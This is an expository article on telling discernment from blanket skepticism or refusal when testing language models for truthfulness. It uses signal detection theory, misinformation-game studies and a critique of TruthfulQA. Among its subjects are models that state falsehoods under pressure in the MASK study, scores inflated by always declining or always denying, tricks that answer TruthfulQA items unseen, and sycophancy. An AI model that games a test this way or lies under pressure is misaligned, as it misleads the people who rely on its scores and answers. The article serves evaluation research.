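# Telling truth discernment from blanket skepticism when testing language models for truthfulness

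## Discernment, skepticism and refusal: the basic measures

A truthfulness test for a language model presents claims or questions and compares the model's responses with known facts. If the test contains only false claims, such as a list of popular misconceptions, a program that answers "false" to everything gets full marks. The test would not reveal that the program also rejects true claims, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Psychologists know this problem from research on people. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues point out in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* that a participant who answers "fake" to every news article will correctly identify all the fake ones.

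Discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Response bias is the overall tendency to answer "true" or "false" whatever the claim. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, call these truth sensitivity and overall threshold. A language model can also abstain, for example by answering "I don't know". Blanket skepticism is a strong bias towards answering "false" or abstaining, whether a claim is true or false. It can earn a model an excellent score on a badly composed test, but it makes the model of little use to anyone who wants to learn from it.

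### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

*Truthful AI* (2021) defines a truthful system as one that mostly avoids false statements, and an honest system as one that asserts nothing it does not believe. An honest model can therefore make sincere mistakes, such as naming the wrong prime minister because its training data are out of date.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test that measures honesty separately from accuracy. They asked each model about a fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. Then they gave the model a reason to say something else and compared its statement with that belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (a correlation of −0.60). An ordinary truthfulness test applies no such pressure and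 mostly measures knowledge, so a good score is weak evidence of honesty.

A model's answers can also be less accurate than its internal representations, even when it has no incentive to lie. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six open-weight models. The classifiers could separate true from false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", almost perfectly. Yet several of the models, before post-training, answered poorly when asked whether such statements were true. Truthfulness tests measure discernment from a model's answers, so by that measure these models had little of it on this task.

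*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines a calibrated model as one that is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. A model that gives every answer with 80% confidence and gets 80% right is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot help a user find which answers are wrong. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) contrasts this model with one that also gets 80% right but reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The second model is overconfident, since its average confidence is 88%, but it is far more useful because a user can see which answers to trust.

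### The evidence scale and the threshold

In the 1940s and 1950s, radar researchers did much of the early work on separating discernment from bias. An operator who reports an aircraft at every flicker on the screen will miss none but will raise many false alarms. Psychologists adopted the resulting framework, signal detection theory, to study perception. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses, from medical diagnosis to jury decisions.

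The theory places each claim on a line according to how much evidence the judge has that it is true, with more evidence towards the right. In a person, this evidence may be a feeling of plausibility. For a language model, Laubrock used the probability of the answer "True" relative to that of "False". Some true claims are familiar and others obscure, so they spread along the line in a bell-shaped heap. False claims form a heap of their own. If the judge has any discernment, the heap of true claims lies further to the right, but the two usually overlap because some true claims sound unlikely and some false ones sound right.

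To turn evidence into an answer, the judge needs a threshold, which the theory calls the criterion. The judge calls every claim above it true and every claim below it false. Four outcomes are possible:

| | Answer "true" | Answer "false" |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | Hit | Miss |
| False claim | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of true claims called true, and the false alarm rate is the share of false claims called true. These two rates contain all the information in the table, because the remaining true claims are misses and the remaining false claims are correct rejections.

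Stanislaw and Todorov illustrate the theory with two heaps of equal width whose centres lie two standard deviations apart (the standard deviation is the usual measure of a heap's width). When the threshold is half a standard deviation above the centre of the false heap, the hit rate is 93% and the false alarm rate is 31%. Raising the threshold to the midpoint between the heaps lowers the rates to 84% and 16%, and raising it to the centre of the true heap lowers them to 50% and about 2%. The judge is equally discerning at all three thresholds, because the heaps have not moved.

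A false alarm rate alone does not reveal its cause. A judge who cannot tell true from false will have many false alarms and many misses. A low threshold also produces many false alarms, but with many hits, as Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues explain in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025). Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires looking at how the judge rates true claims.

### The formulas for d′ and c

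Two formulas turn the percentages back into distances on the evidence scale. Both use a function called z, which takes a percentage and returns the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. For example, z is about −1 for 16%, 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, and about 2 for 98%. In Excel, the function is NORMSINV.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

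d′ (pronounced "d prime") measures discernment. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the centres of the distributions for true and false claims, and 0 means no discernment. A hit rate of 99% with a false alarm rate of 1% gives a d′ of 4.65, which is close to perfect. A negative d′ means the judge calls false claims true more often than true ones. This can happen by chance in a small sample or because the judge mixes up the answer options, but not because the judge's threshold for calling a claim true has shifted.

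The second quantity, c, measures response bias as the distance from the midpoint between the heaps to the threshold. At 0 the judge favours neither answer. A positive value means the judge is skeptical and needs more evidence than a neutral judge before answering "true". If both rates are 1%, c is +2.33, and if both are 99%, it is −2.33. A rise in c does not necessarily mean that the judge has become stricter. If all claims, true or false, come to look less plausible, both heaps move left while the threshold stays where it is, and this also raises c. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, caution against reading a change in bias as proof that the threshold has moved.

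A language model's bias can shift without a similar shift in its discernment. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. The prompts had a much smaller effect on how well the models told unsafe requests from safe ones, and that effect varied by model. A few lines of instruction can evidently shift a model's bias, so shifting bias is an easy way to change a score.

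In the formulas above, a true claim is the signal and "true" is the positive response. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham follow this convention, and so does *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*. The mathematics also works the other way round, and some fields, such as lie detection, treat the lie as the signal. When a study takes false claims as the signal, a "hit" is a false claim called false. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a skeptical judge gets a negative value. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which also reverses its sign. Batailler and colleagues switch conventions within one paper. They first describe a hit as a fake article correctly identified as fake, but their formulas count a real article called real as a hit.

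Studies of language models add further variants. Gupta and Tanwisuth treat an unsafe request as the signal and refusal as the positive response, so a low c means frequent refusal. In Laubrock's work on authorship, AI-written text is the signal and a positive c means a leaning towards answering "human". The safest check is to work out which sign of c the study's definitions would give a judge who always answers "false" or always refuses.

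### Three models compared

Suppose three models each judge 100 true and 100 false claims. Model A labels 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false claims as true. Model B labels 50% of the true claims and 2% of the false claims as true. Model C labels every claim as false.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.05 | 0 (by convention) |
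| c | −0.22 | +1.03 | no finite value |
| Correct on the false claims alone | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| Correct on all 200 claims | 85% | 74% | 50% |

A and B discern almost equally well but have different thresholds. A leans slightly towards "true", and B is markedly skeptical. If A adopted B's threshold, it would call about 53% of the true claims and 2% of the false ones true. Its score on the false claims would rise from 80% to 98% with no change in its discernment. B's threshold may suit a use in which accepting a false claim does far more harm than rejecting a true one. But scoring only the false claims ranks the model with no discernment first and the model with the most discernment last.

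When true claims are added, C correctly ranks last, but the share of correct answers still mixes discernment with bias. A scores 11 points higher than B on the full set, though it is hardly any better at discernment. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate has the same problem, giving 70 points for A and 48 for B. Stanislaw and Todorov list both measures among those that confound discernment with bias.

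C needs a special rule because z has no finite value at 0%. Stanislaw and Todorov report that most researchers set d′ to 0 when both rates are 0. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total number of claims of each kind, before calculating the rates. With this correction, C's bias is about +2.58 with 100 claims of each kind and about +3.29 with 1,000, so the exact figure depends on the number of claims in the test.

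### The ROC curve

A single pair of rates describes a model at only one threshold, so the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the pairs for all thresholds, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. A very strict threshold puts the model in the bottom left corner, where it calls nothing true. As the threshold loosens, the point moves up and to the right until it reaches the top right corner, where the model calls everything true. If the model has no discernment, both rates rise equally and the curve is a straight diagonal. Discernment makes hits accumulate faster than false alarms, which bows the curve towards the top left.

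The area under this curve (AUC) summarizes discernment as a single number, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has more evidence behind it than a randomly chosen false one. Under the assumptions behind d′, A and B both have an AUC of about 0.93.

C sits in the bottom left corner, where every ROC curve starts, so its answers are compatible with any amount of discernment. The 0 in the table means only that these answers show none. To find out more, a tester needs graded responses, such as ratings from 1 to 7, or, for an open model, the probabilities behind its answers. Laubrock used such probabilities and derived d′ from the AUC, a method that works even when a model gives nearly the same answer to every item.

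Graded responses also allow a check on d′, which is free of bias only if both distributions of evidence are bell-shaped and equally wide. Language models may not meet this condition. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) put factual questions to three small open models and found in all 42 conditions that the evidence was more spread out for right answers than for wrong ones. For the models trained to follow instructions, the spread for wrong answers was often only about 0.6 times as large. The study compared the models' own right and wrong answers, so the result may not hold for true and false claims. A and B are nearly tied if the widths are equal, but if the 0.6 ratio applied to them, their AUCs would be about 0.94 and 0.85, and A would clearly be the better judge.

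### Refusal as a third response

All of this assumes two possible responses, but a language model can also decline to answer. Declining is different from answering "false". Model C states a falsehood every time it is given a true claim, but a model that declines every item states no falsehoods, and so meets the wording of the definition in *Truthful AI* while giving its user no information. Honesty scores have the same loophole. Ren and colleagues define their honesty score as one minus the share of lies and record evasive responses separately from lies, so a model that evaded every question would score 100%.

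A tester who still wants to compute d′ and c must decide how to count refusals. Suppose a model calls 60 of 100 true claims true and 5 false, and declines the other 35. Of 100 false claims, it calls 5 true and 60 false, and declines 35. If a refusal counts as a failure to answer "true", the hit rate is 60% and the false alarm rate is 5%. This gives a d′ of 1.90 and a c of +0.70, so the model looks skeptical and moderately discerning. If the tester drops the refusals, the rates become 92% and 8%, d′ rises to 2.85 and c falls to 0, so the same 200 responses make the model look unbiased and more discerning. Dropping refusals also makes the set of scored claims depend on what the model declined, and it may have declined exactly the claims it would have got wrong.

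Refusals also vary. Gupta and Tanwisuth note that evaluators often score a clarifying question as a refusal, although asking what the user means differs from declining to answer.

The decision to decline also rests on different evidence. A model needs evidence about a claim to judge it, but to decide whether to answer an open question, such as the year a treaty came into force, it needs some indication of whether its own answer would be right. Cacioli treats the point at which a model abstains as a threshold on this second kind of evidence, which is used to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A model may judge claims well and still decline the wrong questions.

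## What misinformation research found when it separated the two

Many experiments on protecting people from misinformation measured only whether participants came to believe fewer false claims. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 42 studies of inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened dose of misinformation so that they will resist it later. Of these, 31 measured belief in misinformation and 26 measured belief in real information, but only 12 reported discernment.

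Some researchers collected data on true news but left them out of their main results. Basol and colleagues (2020) used 18 false and three true news items to test a game meant to counter misinformation, but their paper covered only the false ones, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out. Maertens and colleagues (2021) excluded the true items from their main analysis of the same game.

A test that leaves out true claims can hide harm. Clayton and colleagues (2020) found that a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Most of the news people encounter is true, so Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, expect any intervention that makes people doubt everything to do harm overall. Suppose 95 of the 100 headlines a person sees are true, and a warning leads the person to reject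 an extra 5% of the true ones and an extra 15% of the false ones. The person is then wrong about nearly five more true headlines and right about less than one more false headline, but a test with only false headlines would detect only the improvement.

Batailler and colleagues (2022) were the first to apply signal detection theory to fake news. They reanalysed two older data sets using d′ and c, and looked at the effects of partisan bias, analytical thinking and earlier exposure to a headline. They also recommended that later studies use ROC curves, which need weaker assumptions, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham did so.

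### Two popular games

The psychologists Roozenbeek and van der Linden designed Bad News, a browser game in which the player produces fake news and has to gain followers without losing credibility. The player practises six techniques in about 15 minutes, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. People have played it more than a million times. Go Viral! is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19, supported by the UK Cabinet Office, the World Health Organization and the United Nations.

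Modirrousta-Galian and Higham screened 41 papers and found five that tested one of these games and had usable ratings of both true and false news. In all five, participants rated news items from 1 to 7 before and after playing. The reanalysis treated each point on the scale as a possible threshold. At a threshold of 4, for example, the hit rate is the share of true items rated 4 or higher, and the false alarm rate is the share of false items rated 4 or higher. Plotting the two rates against each other across thresholds gives an ROC curve, from which the AUC is calculated.

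For response bias they used an index called B″D, which makes no assumption about bell-shaped distributions. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate:

B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − H × F] ÷ [(1 − H)(1 − F) + H × F]

It runs from −1 for a judge who calls everything true to +1 for one who calls everything false. It is −0.38 for model A and +0.96 for model B from the previous section. The reanalysis averaged it over the points of the rating scale.

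The table shows selected results. The d columns give effect sizes, which are changes measured in standard deviations. This d is different from d′. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Experiment | People | AUC before → after | d | Bias before → after | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, first study (2019) | 13,564 | 0.88 → 0.91 | 0.17 | −0.09 → 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Bad News, 21 news items (2020) | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.24 | 0.47 |
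| Tetris, control group of the same study | 102 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.03 → 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Bad News, item set A (2020) | 480 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.21 → 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Bad News, item set B (2020) | 480 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Bad News, nine-week study (2021) | 54 | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.05 → 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Go Viral!, online players (2021) | 1,771 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.27 |

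In most rows, the players became clearly more skeptical but barely more discerning. For the nine-week study, "after" averages two later tests. The extra skepticism was plain straight after the game but had faded by the ninth week. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham pooled all the experiments and found that discernment rose by 0.17 standard deviations in the groups that played one of the games and by 0.09 in the control groups, a difference that chance could easily produce. Skepticism rose by 0.57 in the game groups and 0.16 in the control groups, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

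The published figures do not demonstrate that the games improved discernment, but they do not rule out a modest gain. They imply a margin of error of about 0.3 either way on the difference of 0.08.

It is also unclear why players became more skeptical. Several of the tests contained far more false items than true ones, so participants may have noticed that "unreliable" was usually the right answer. This cannot be the whole explanation, because players also grew more skeptical in the Go Viral! tests, which had equal numbers of true and false items. The games may also teach people to notice techniques that appear in real news. Hart and colleagues (2020) found highly polarized coverage of COVID-19 in six reputable American newspapers, and polarization is one of the six techniques in Bad News.

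### True items that people already know

The 2019 study, by far the largest, did show a gain in discernment, which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute to its choice of headlines. Its two true headlines, one about Donald Trump's plan for a border wall and the other about Brexit, covered stories that had been widely reported. The study's researchers made up the three false headlines, such as one saying that a pay dispute would delay a season of *Game of Thrones*. Before the game, players gave the true headlines an average of 6.10 out of 7 and the false ones 2.61.

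A player who becomes suspicious of everything will still believe that Trump wanted a wall, but can easily rate the *Game of Thrones* story as less credible. General suspicion then lowers the false alarm rate and leaves the hit rate unchanged, which looks the same as better discernment. Using the AUC does not prevent this, because it removes the effect of a shift in threshold but cannot correct for true items that are too well known to lose credibility.

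In 2020, Basol and colleagues used more obscure true items, such as a report that television ratings for the Super Bowl had hit a ten-year low. Participants gave true items the top rating only about 10% of the time, compared with 60% in the 2019 study. With these items, players became more skeptical but no more discerning. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's explanation fits the data, though they arrived at it after seeing the results.

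Results can also mislead when the first and last tests use different items. In one Go Viral! study, players' discernment had improved on a follow-up test a week later, which used new headlines. The control group, who had played Tetris, had improved too, so the new headlines were probably just easier.

The usual safeguard is counterbalancing, in which half the participants see the two sets of items in the opposite order. Iyengar and colleagues did not do this when they tested Bad News on 1,002 adults from Indian universities, and reanalysis of their data gave the largest gain in discernment for the game (d = 0.45). Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with counterbalancing, using the same headlines and 150 Indian participants. The AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and response bias did not change reliably either.

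The order of the headlines does not fully explain the difference between these two studies. The 74 participants who saw the headlines in the original order did not become more discerning either, although they became somewhat more skeptical. The headlines were older by then, and the participants came from an online panel instead of universities. Seabrooke and colleagues had also chosen their sample size to detect an effect of 0.30, so they could have missed a smaller one. Each of their tests contained only two true headlines, which makes any estimate of the hit rate rough.

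### Why a gap between mean ratings can mislead

Researchers who do include true items often compare the mean ratings of true and false news, and conclude that discernment has improved if the gap widens after an intervention. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, show that the gap can widen even when discernment has not changed.

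In a hypothetical example, a reader looks at ten true and ten false headlines and finds each one convincing, unclear or dubious. After playing a game, the reader has the same impression of every headline but rates them more harshly.

| Impression | True headlines | False headlines | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Unclear | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Dubious | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

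After the game, the reader is no better at telling true headlines from false ones. The AUC, which depends only on the order of the ratings, is 0.78 both before and after. But the mean rating falls from 4.4 to 3.8 for true headlines and from 3.6 to 2.2 for false ones, so the gap between the means doubles from 0.8 to 1.6. Someone comparing only the means would conclude that the game had helped a lot. The mean for false headlines fell more because more of them were in the dubious group, where the ratings changed most.

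Higham and colleagues make the same point with three imaginary judges of equal discernment. The gap between the means is 1.00 for the first judge, who uses all of a seven-point scale. It is 1.18 for a second, stricter judge, and 2.18 for a third, who is no stricter than the first but gives mostly 1s and 7s. The AUC varies by only 0.019 across the three.

They also found a real case in an experiment by Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in which 1,216 people rated news before and after playing Bad News. Ratings of both true and false news fell afterward. Ratings of false news fell further, which suggested better discernment, but the AUC rose only from 0.82 to 0.83, while B″D rose from 0.11 to 0.25.

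The difference between hit and false alarm rates depends on bias as well as discernment, as the previous section explained. A larger drop in belief in false claims than in true ones therefore doesn't by itself show that people have become better at telling them apart.

### Conflicting meta-analyses

The developers' side has since answered with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos improved discernment without making participants more uniformly skeptical or credulous.

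*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that pools 30 experiments, reports contrary results. Prebunking means preparing people for misinformation before they meet it. Inoculation, media literacy training and an exercise in writing letters to elders all made people stricter without reliably improving discernment. The table shows the estimated effects of four of the preprint's interventions compared with control groups, with 95% intervals in brackets.

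| Intervention | People | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.21) |
| Media literacy | 5,015 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| Accuracy prompts | 1,150 | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.20) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) |
| Financial incentives | 1,246 | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |

Much of the conflict may come from what each analysis included. The preprint's figure of 30,530 people comes from an extended analysis with several test dates. The main comparison has 19,260 people, only 729 of whom received inoculation alone. That is a small sample for judging inoculation, and the interval is consistent with a small benefit. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham covered only Bad News and Go Viral!, whereas Simchon and colleagues also included videos.

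The preprint's treatment of ratings raises another doubt. To calculate d′, its researchers converted ratings into true-or-false answers. The midpoint of a seven-point scale fits neither answer, so they treated midpoint ratings as missing and excluded participants with missing values. They lost 27.68% of participants overall, and people who choose the midpoint may well differ from those who do not. A check restricted to scales without a midpoint included no inoculation studies.

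The statistical models differ too. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated an AUC for each participant, often from only two or three true items, which makes the individual figures very noisy. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates results for many people and experiments together and can detect an average gain too small to show in any one experiment. The two analyses may be closer on discernment than their conclusions suggest, since players in the earlier one also improved slightly at it.

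The disagreement about skepticism is harder to explain this way, because a more sensitive model should make a real shift in bias easier to detect, and Simchon and colleagues found none. Differences in the interventions and the news items are more likely causes.

Who ran the experiments also matters. Van der Linden, who co-designed Bad News, is an author of the meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues, and Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all its data come from the research group's own studies. Adding more of these studies would not remove a flaw they all shared. For example, their false items might have carried clear but unrealistic signs of being false, which training could teach people to spot without helping them much with real news. Stafford has no evidence of such a flaw, praises the open data and preregistration, and came away more inclined to think that inoculation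 works. The critics are also a small group, with Higham and Modirrousta-Galian both authors of all three critical papers described so far.

Evidence from other teams is mixed. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) collected their own data from 353 Canadian undergraduates and found that the game made them more skeptical, with little if any effect on discernment. Stafford also cites *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes and colleagues, 2024) as independent support for the critics.

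Axelsson and colleagues (2024), who include both designers of Bad News, got a more favourable result in a Swedish classroom study. Among 516 students aged 16 to 19, the AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91. Seabrooke and colleagues regard the effect as negligible because its d was 0.06, but that is hard to reconcile with the 2019 study, where a smaller rise in AUC gave a d of 0.17. The classroom study had no control group, so something other than the game may have caused the improvement.

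Several claims that inoculation works rested on measurements that could not distinguish better discernment from greater skepticism. Studies of Bad News have found a rise in skepticism more consistently than a rise in discernment, and any gain in discernment is probably small. The evidence does not show, however, that inoculation in general produces only skepticism.

### What has improved discernment

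People distinguish true news from false fairly well without training. Pooled results from 194,438 participants show a large difference between ratings of true and false news (d = 1.12). They also show a smaller skeptical bias (d = 0.32), meaning that people doubt true news more than they believe false news. Interventions therefore have more room to increase belief in true news than to reduce belief in false news, and a general warning adds to people's existing skepticism.

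Bad News concentrates on false news. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest this is one reason it does little for discernment, which also requires recognizing true news. They add that people often judge headlines better than chance while believing they are guessing or following intuition. A short list of warning signs may add little to that kind of knowledge.

Practice with feedback may improve discernment. Leder and colleagues (2024) had players of Bad News and a similar game also do exercises that gave them feedback on their judgements. Discernment improved compared with the game alone, mainly because players became better at recognizing real news. In their fourth experiment, with 2,558 people, those who played Bad News without feedback became more skeptical (d = 0.35) but no more discerning (d = −0.05). With feedback, skepticism rose less than half as much (d = 0.16) and discernment rose very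 slightly (d = 0.06).

In the sixth experiment, players who received feedback gained more discernment (0.19) and became a little less skeptical (−0.10), but the fifth experiment found no reliable change in either. Seabrooke and colleagues consider the gains negligible. They are modest, but unusual in that people improved without becoming more skeptical overall.

In the preprint, financial incentives had the clearest effect, raising d′ by 0.20 without changing the threshold. Participants learn nothing about the news from being paid, so they must already have had some discernment that they were not using. Accuracy prompts, which offer no payment, made no reliable difference.

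The preprint also reports that improvements in discernment became evident after three to four weeks. But in its supplementary results, the control group's d′ rose by 0.15 and 0.18 at those times, and the interventions cannot explain those gains. Easier items, practice with the test or the loss of less careful participants could each produce the same pattern.

In the same data, people who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking were both more discerning and more skeptical, and so were people over 50 compared with those under 30. A high c alone therefore does not show that someone is a poor judge of news.

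### Accepting claims that suit one's own views

People often require less evidence for claims that suit them, so a single threshold per person doesn't fully describe how they judge claims. Gawronski and colleagues therefore add a third factor, myside bias, to truth sensitivity and overall threshold. Myside bias is the tendency to accept claims more readily when they agree with one's views.

For example, a hypothetical voter judges equal numbers of true and false claims, half of which flatter the voter's own party (congenial) and half its rival (uncongenial).

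| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial claims | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Uncongenial claims | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| All claims together | 67% | 33% | 0.9 | 0 |

The voter is equally discerning about both parties but has a much lower threshold for believing good news about the favoured one. In the bottom row, which pools the claims, credulity about one party and skepticism about the other cancel out, so the voter appears to have no response bias. Pooling also makes discernment look slightly worse than it is. The tester can detect myside bias only by calculating c separately for each kind of claim and comparing the results, which here differ by one standard deviation.

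The mix of claims can distort the score much more than this. If every true claim in the test were congenial and every false one uncongenial, the voter would accept 84% of the true claims and 16% of the false ones, for a d′ of 2. If every true claim were uncongenial and every false one congenial, the voter would accept 50% of each, for a d′ of 0. Because the same voter could seem highly discerning or not discerning at all, a test on politically charged subjects needs both true and false claims that favour each side.

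Myside bias is also a reason to doubt that gullibility is the main problem. The voter in the example accepts half of the false claims that favour their own party, but also rejects half of the true claims that favour its rival. The related fault in language models is sycophancy, where a model leans towards the user's views even if it has none of its own.

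## Checking whether a benchmark's score rewards refusal or denial

Benchmarks for language models can confuse discernment with caution just as the studies of Bad News did. A reader can often detect this without running a model, by working out what a few mindless strategies would earn. A constant strategy is a rule that gives the same kind of response to every item. Three are worth trying on any benchmark:

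- Always decline: answer "I don't know" to everything.
- Always deny: call every claim false, or reject the premise of every question.
- Always guess: give a best answer to every question, however unsure.

A reader first needs the exact scoring formula and the grading rules, especially whether "I don't know" counts as right, wrong or neither. The reader can then calculate the scores for the first two strategies. The score for the third also depends on how many questions the model would get right if it answered all of them. On a multiple-choice test, the minimum is what random guessing would get, such as 25% with four options. The last step is to see where each score would fall in the published ranking. If a strategy that requires no knowledge ranks near the top, a high score is not evidence of discernment.

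A model can earn full marks by always declining on a test made only of unanswerable questions, or by always denying on a list of misconceptions. Most benchmarks are less one-sided, and whether they reward refusal or denial depends on which of their scores one reads.

### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular belief, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The questions are meant to test for falsehoods that models pick up by imitating human text. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote them to get false answers from GPT-3, then a leading model, and dropped those it consistently got right.

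"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" and "I don't know" qualify. The paper points out that a model that always answered "No comment" would be perfectly truthful, so it also reports whether each answer is informative.

| | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Always "No comment" | 100% | 0% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% |
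| Best model (GPT-3 with a "helpful" prompt) | 58% | 21% |

Always declining to answer scores higher than the human participant on truth alone, but comes last on the combined measure of truth and informativeness. GPT-3 also scores lower on the combined measure, because nearly two thirds of its true answers told the reader nothing useful. Different prompts changed how often GPT-3 was truthful, but had no significant effect on how often it was both truthful and informative. A change in how readily the model commits to an answer would produce this pattern.

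The study became known for finding that larger models were less truthful. Smaller models did better partly because they said little. When asked about the mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which offered no way to decline, so evasive answers cannot explain the whole trend. The trend has since reversed, and the most capable models now tend to score highest.

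Many later studies used the multiple-choice version, where denial is the more useful strategy. Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed how far a test-taker could get without reading the questions. Turner worked through 256 of them and found two tricks. One is to eliminate any option that implies another. If "Jesus turned water into wine" were right, "water can be turned into wine" would be right too, but only one option can be right. The other is to pick the odd one out. For a question about staring at your own reflection in a lake, five options describe something that happens to you, such as drowning or falling in love with yourself. The sixth, correct option is that nothing happens.

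Picking the odd one out was right 73% of the time, compared with 22.4% for random guessing and 60% for GPT-4 when it was released. Combining the tricks gave 79.6% by Turner's labels, though a logical error in the labelling may make this figure slightly too high. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the tricks without seeing the questions, it reached 66.6%.

A multiple-choice question built around a myth tends to have several wrong options that restate the myth and one right option that rejects it, so a model that generally leans towards "no" will often choose the right answer. The option that differs from the others is not always a denial, however.

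In response, Lin, Chua and Evans released a version with one right and one wrong answer per question, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025). They doubted that models had exploited the old format much, because nearly all of them scored higher with two options than with the original five or six. That comparison is weak evidence because random guessing scores 50% with two options and only about 22% with the original set, so a model could have used the tricks on some questions and still done better on the new version. Models may also have become better at such tricks since. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2026) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without answer options, and found that models trained to reason before answering were especially good at using the options.

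The new version still favours denial. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers' wording, including length, number of negations and amount of hedging. It correctly labelled 68.9% of the 1,580 answers as true or false without access to the questions. Removing the two features that capture negation lowered its accuracy to 58.2%. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones.

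According to the online summary of *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A test-taker who always favored denial, choosing the answer that opened with a negation and guessing at random when both or neither did, would be right roughly 60% of the time. This modest advantage over chance is enough to distort a comparison between two models that differ mainly in how readily they say no.

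Training on TruthfulQA can do more harm than testing on it. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the benchmark to judge truth from the internal representations of nine language models. They then tested them on 131 new questions about similar misconceptions, in which the false answers were longer, hedged and opened with a negation, while the true ones were plain assertions. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B was right only 26.7% of the time, far below chance. After training on a cleaned set of TruthfulQA questions, it was right 45.0% of the time, and four of the other eight classifiers also improved clearly. On questions written without regard to style, the choice of training set made no clear difference. Some of the classifiers had evidently learned to recognize the style of a debunking, but the test reversed several features at once, so it can't isolate the effect of negation.

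The cleaned set keeps 476 of the 790 questions and reduces the accuracy of the wording classifier to 52.2%. Some subjects lose most of their questions, with only six of 22 remaining on superstitions. Namjoo and colleagues accept that the right answer to a question about a misconception is often negative. The benchmark therefore leans towards denial partly because of its subject, and better wording alone would not remove that lean.

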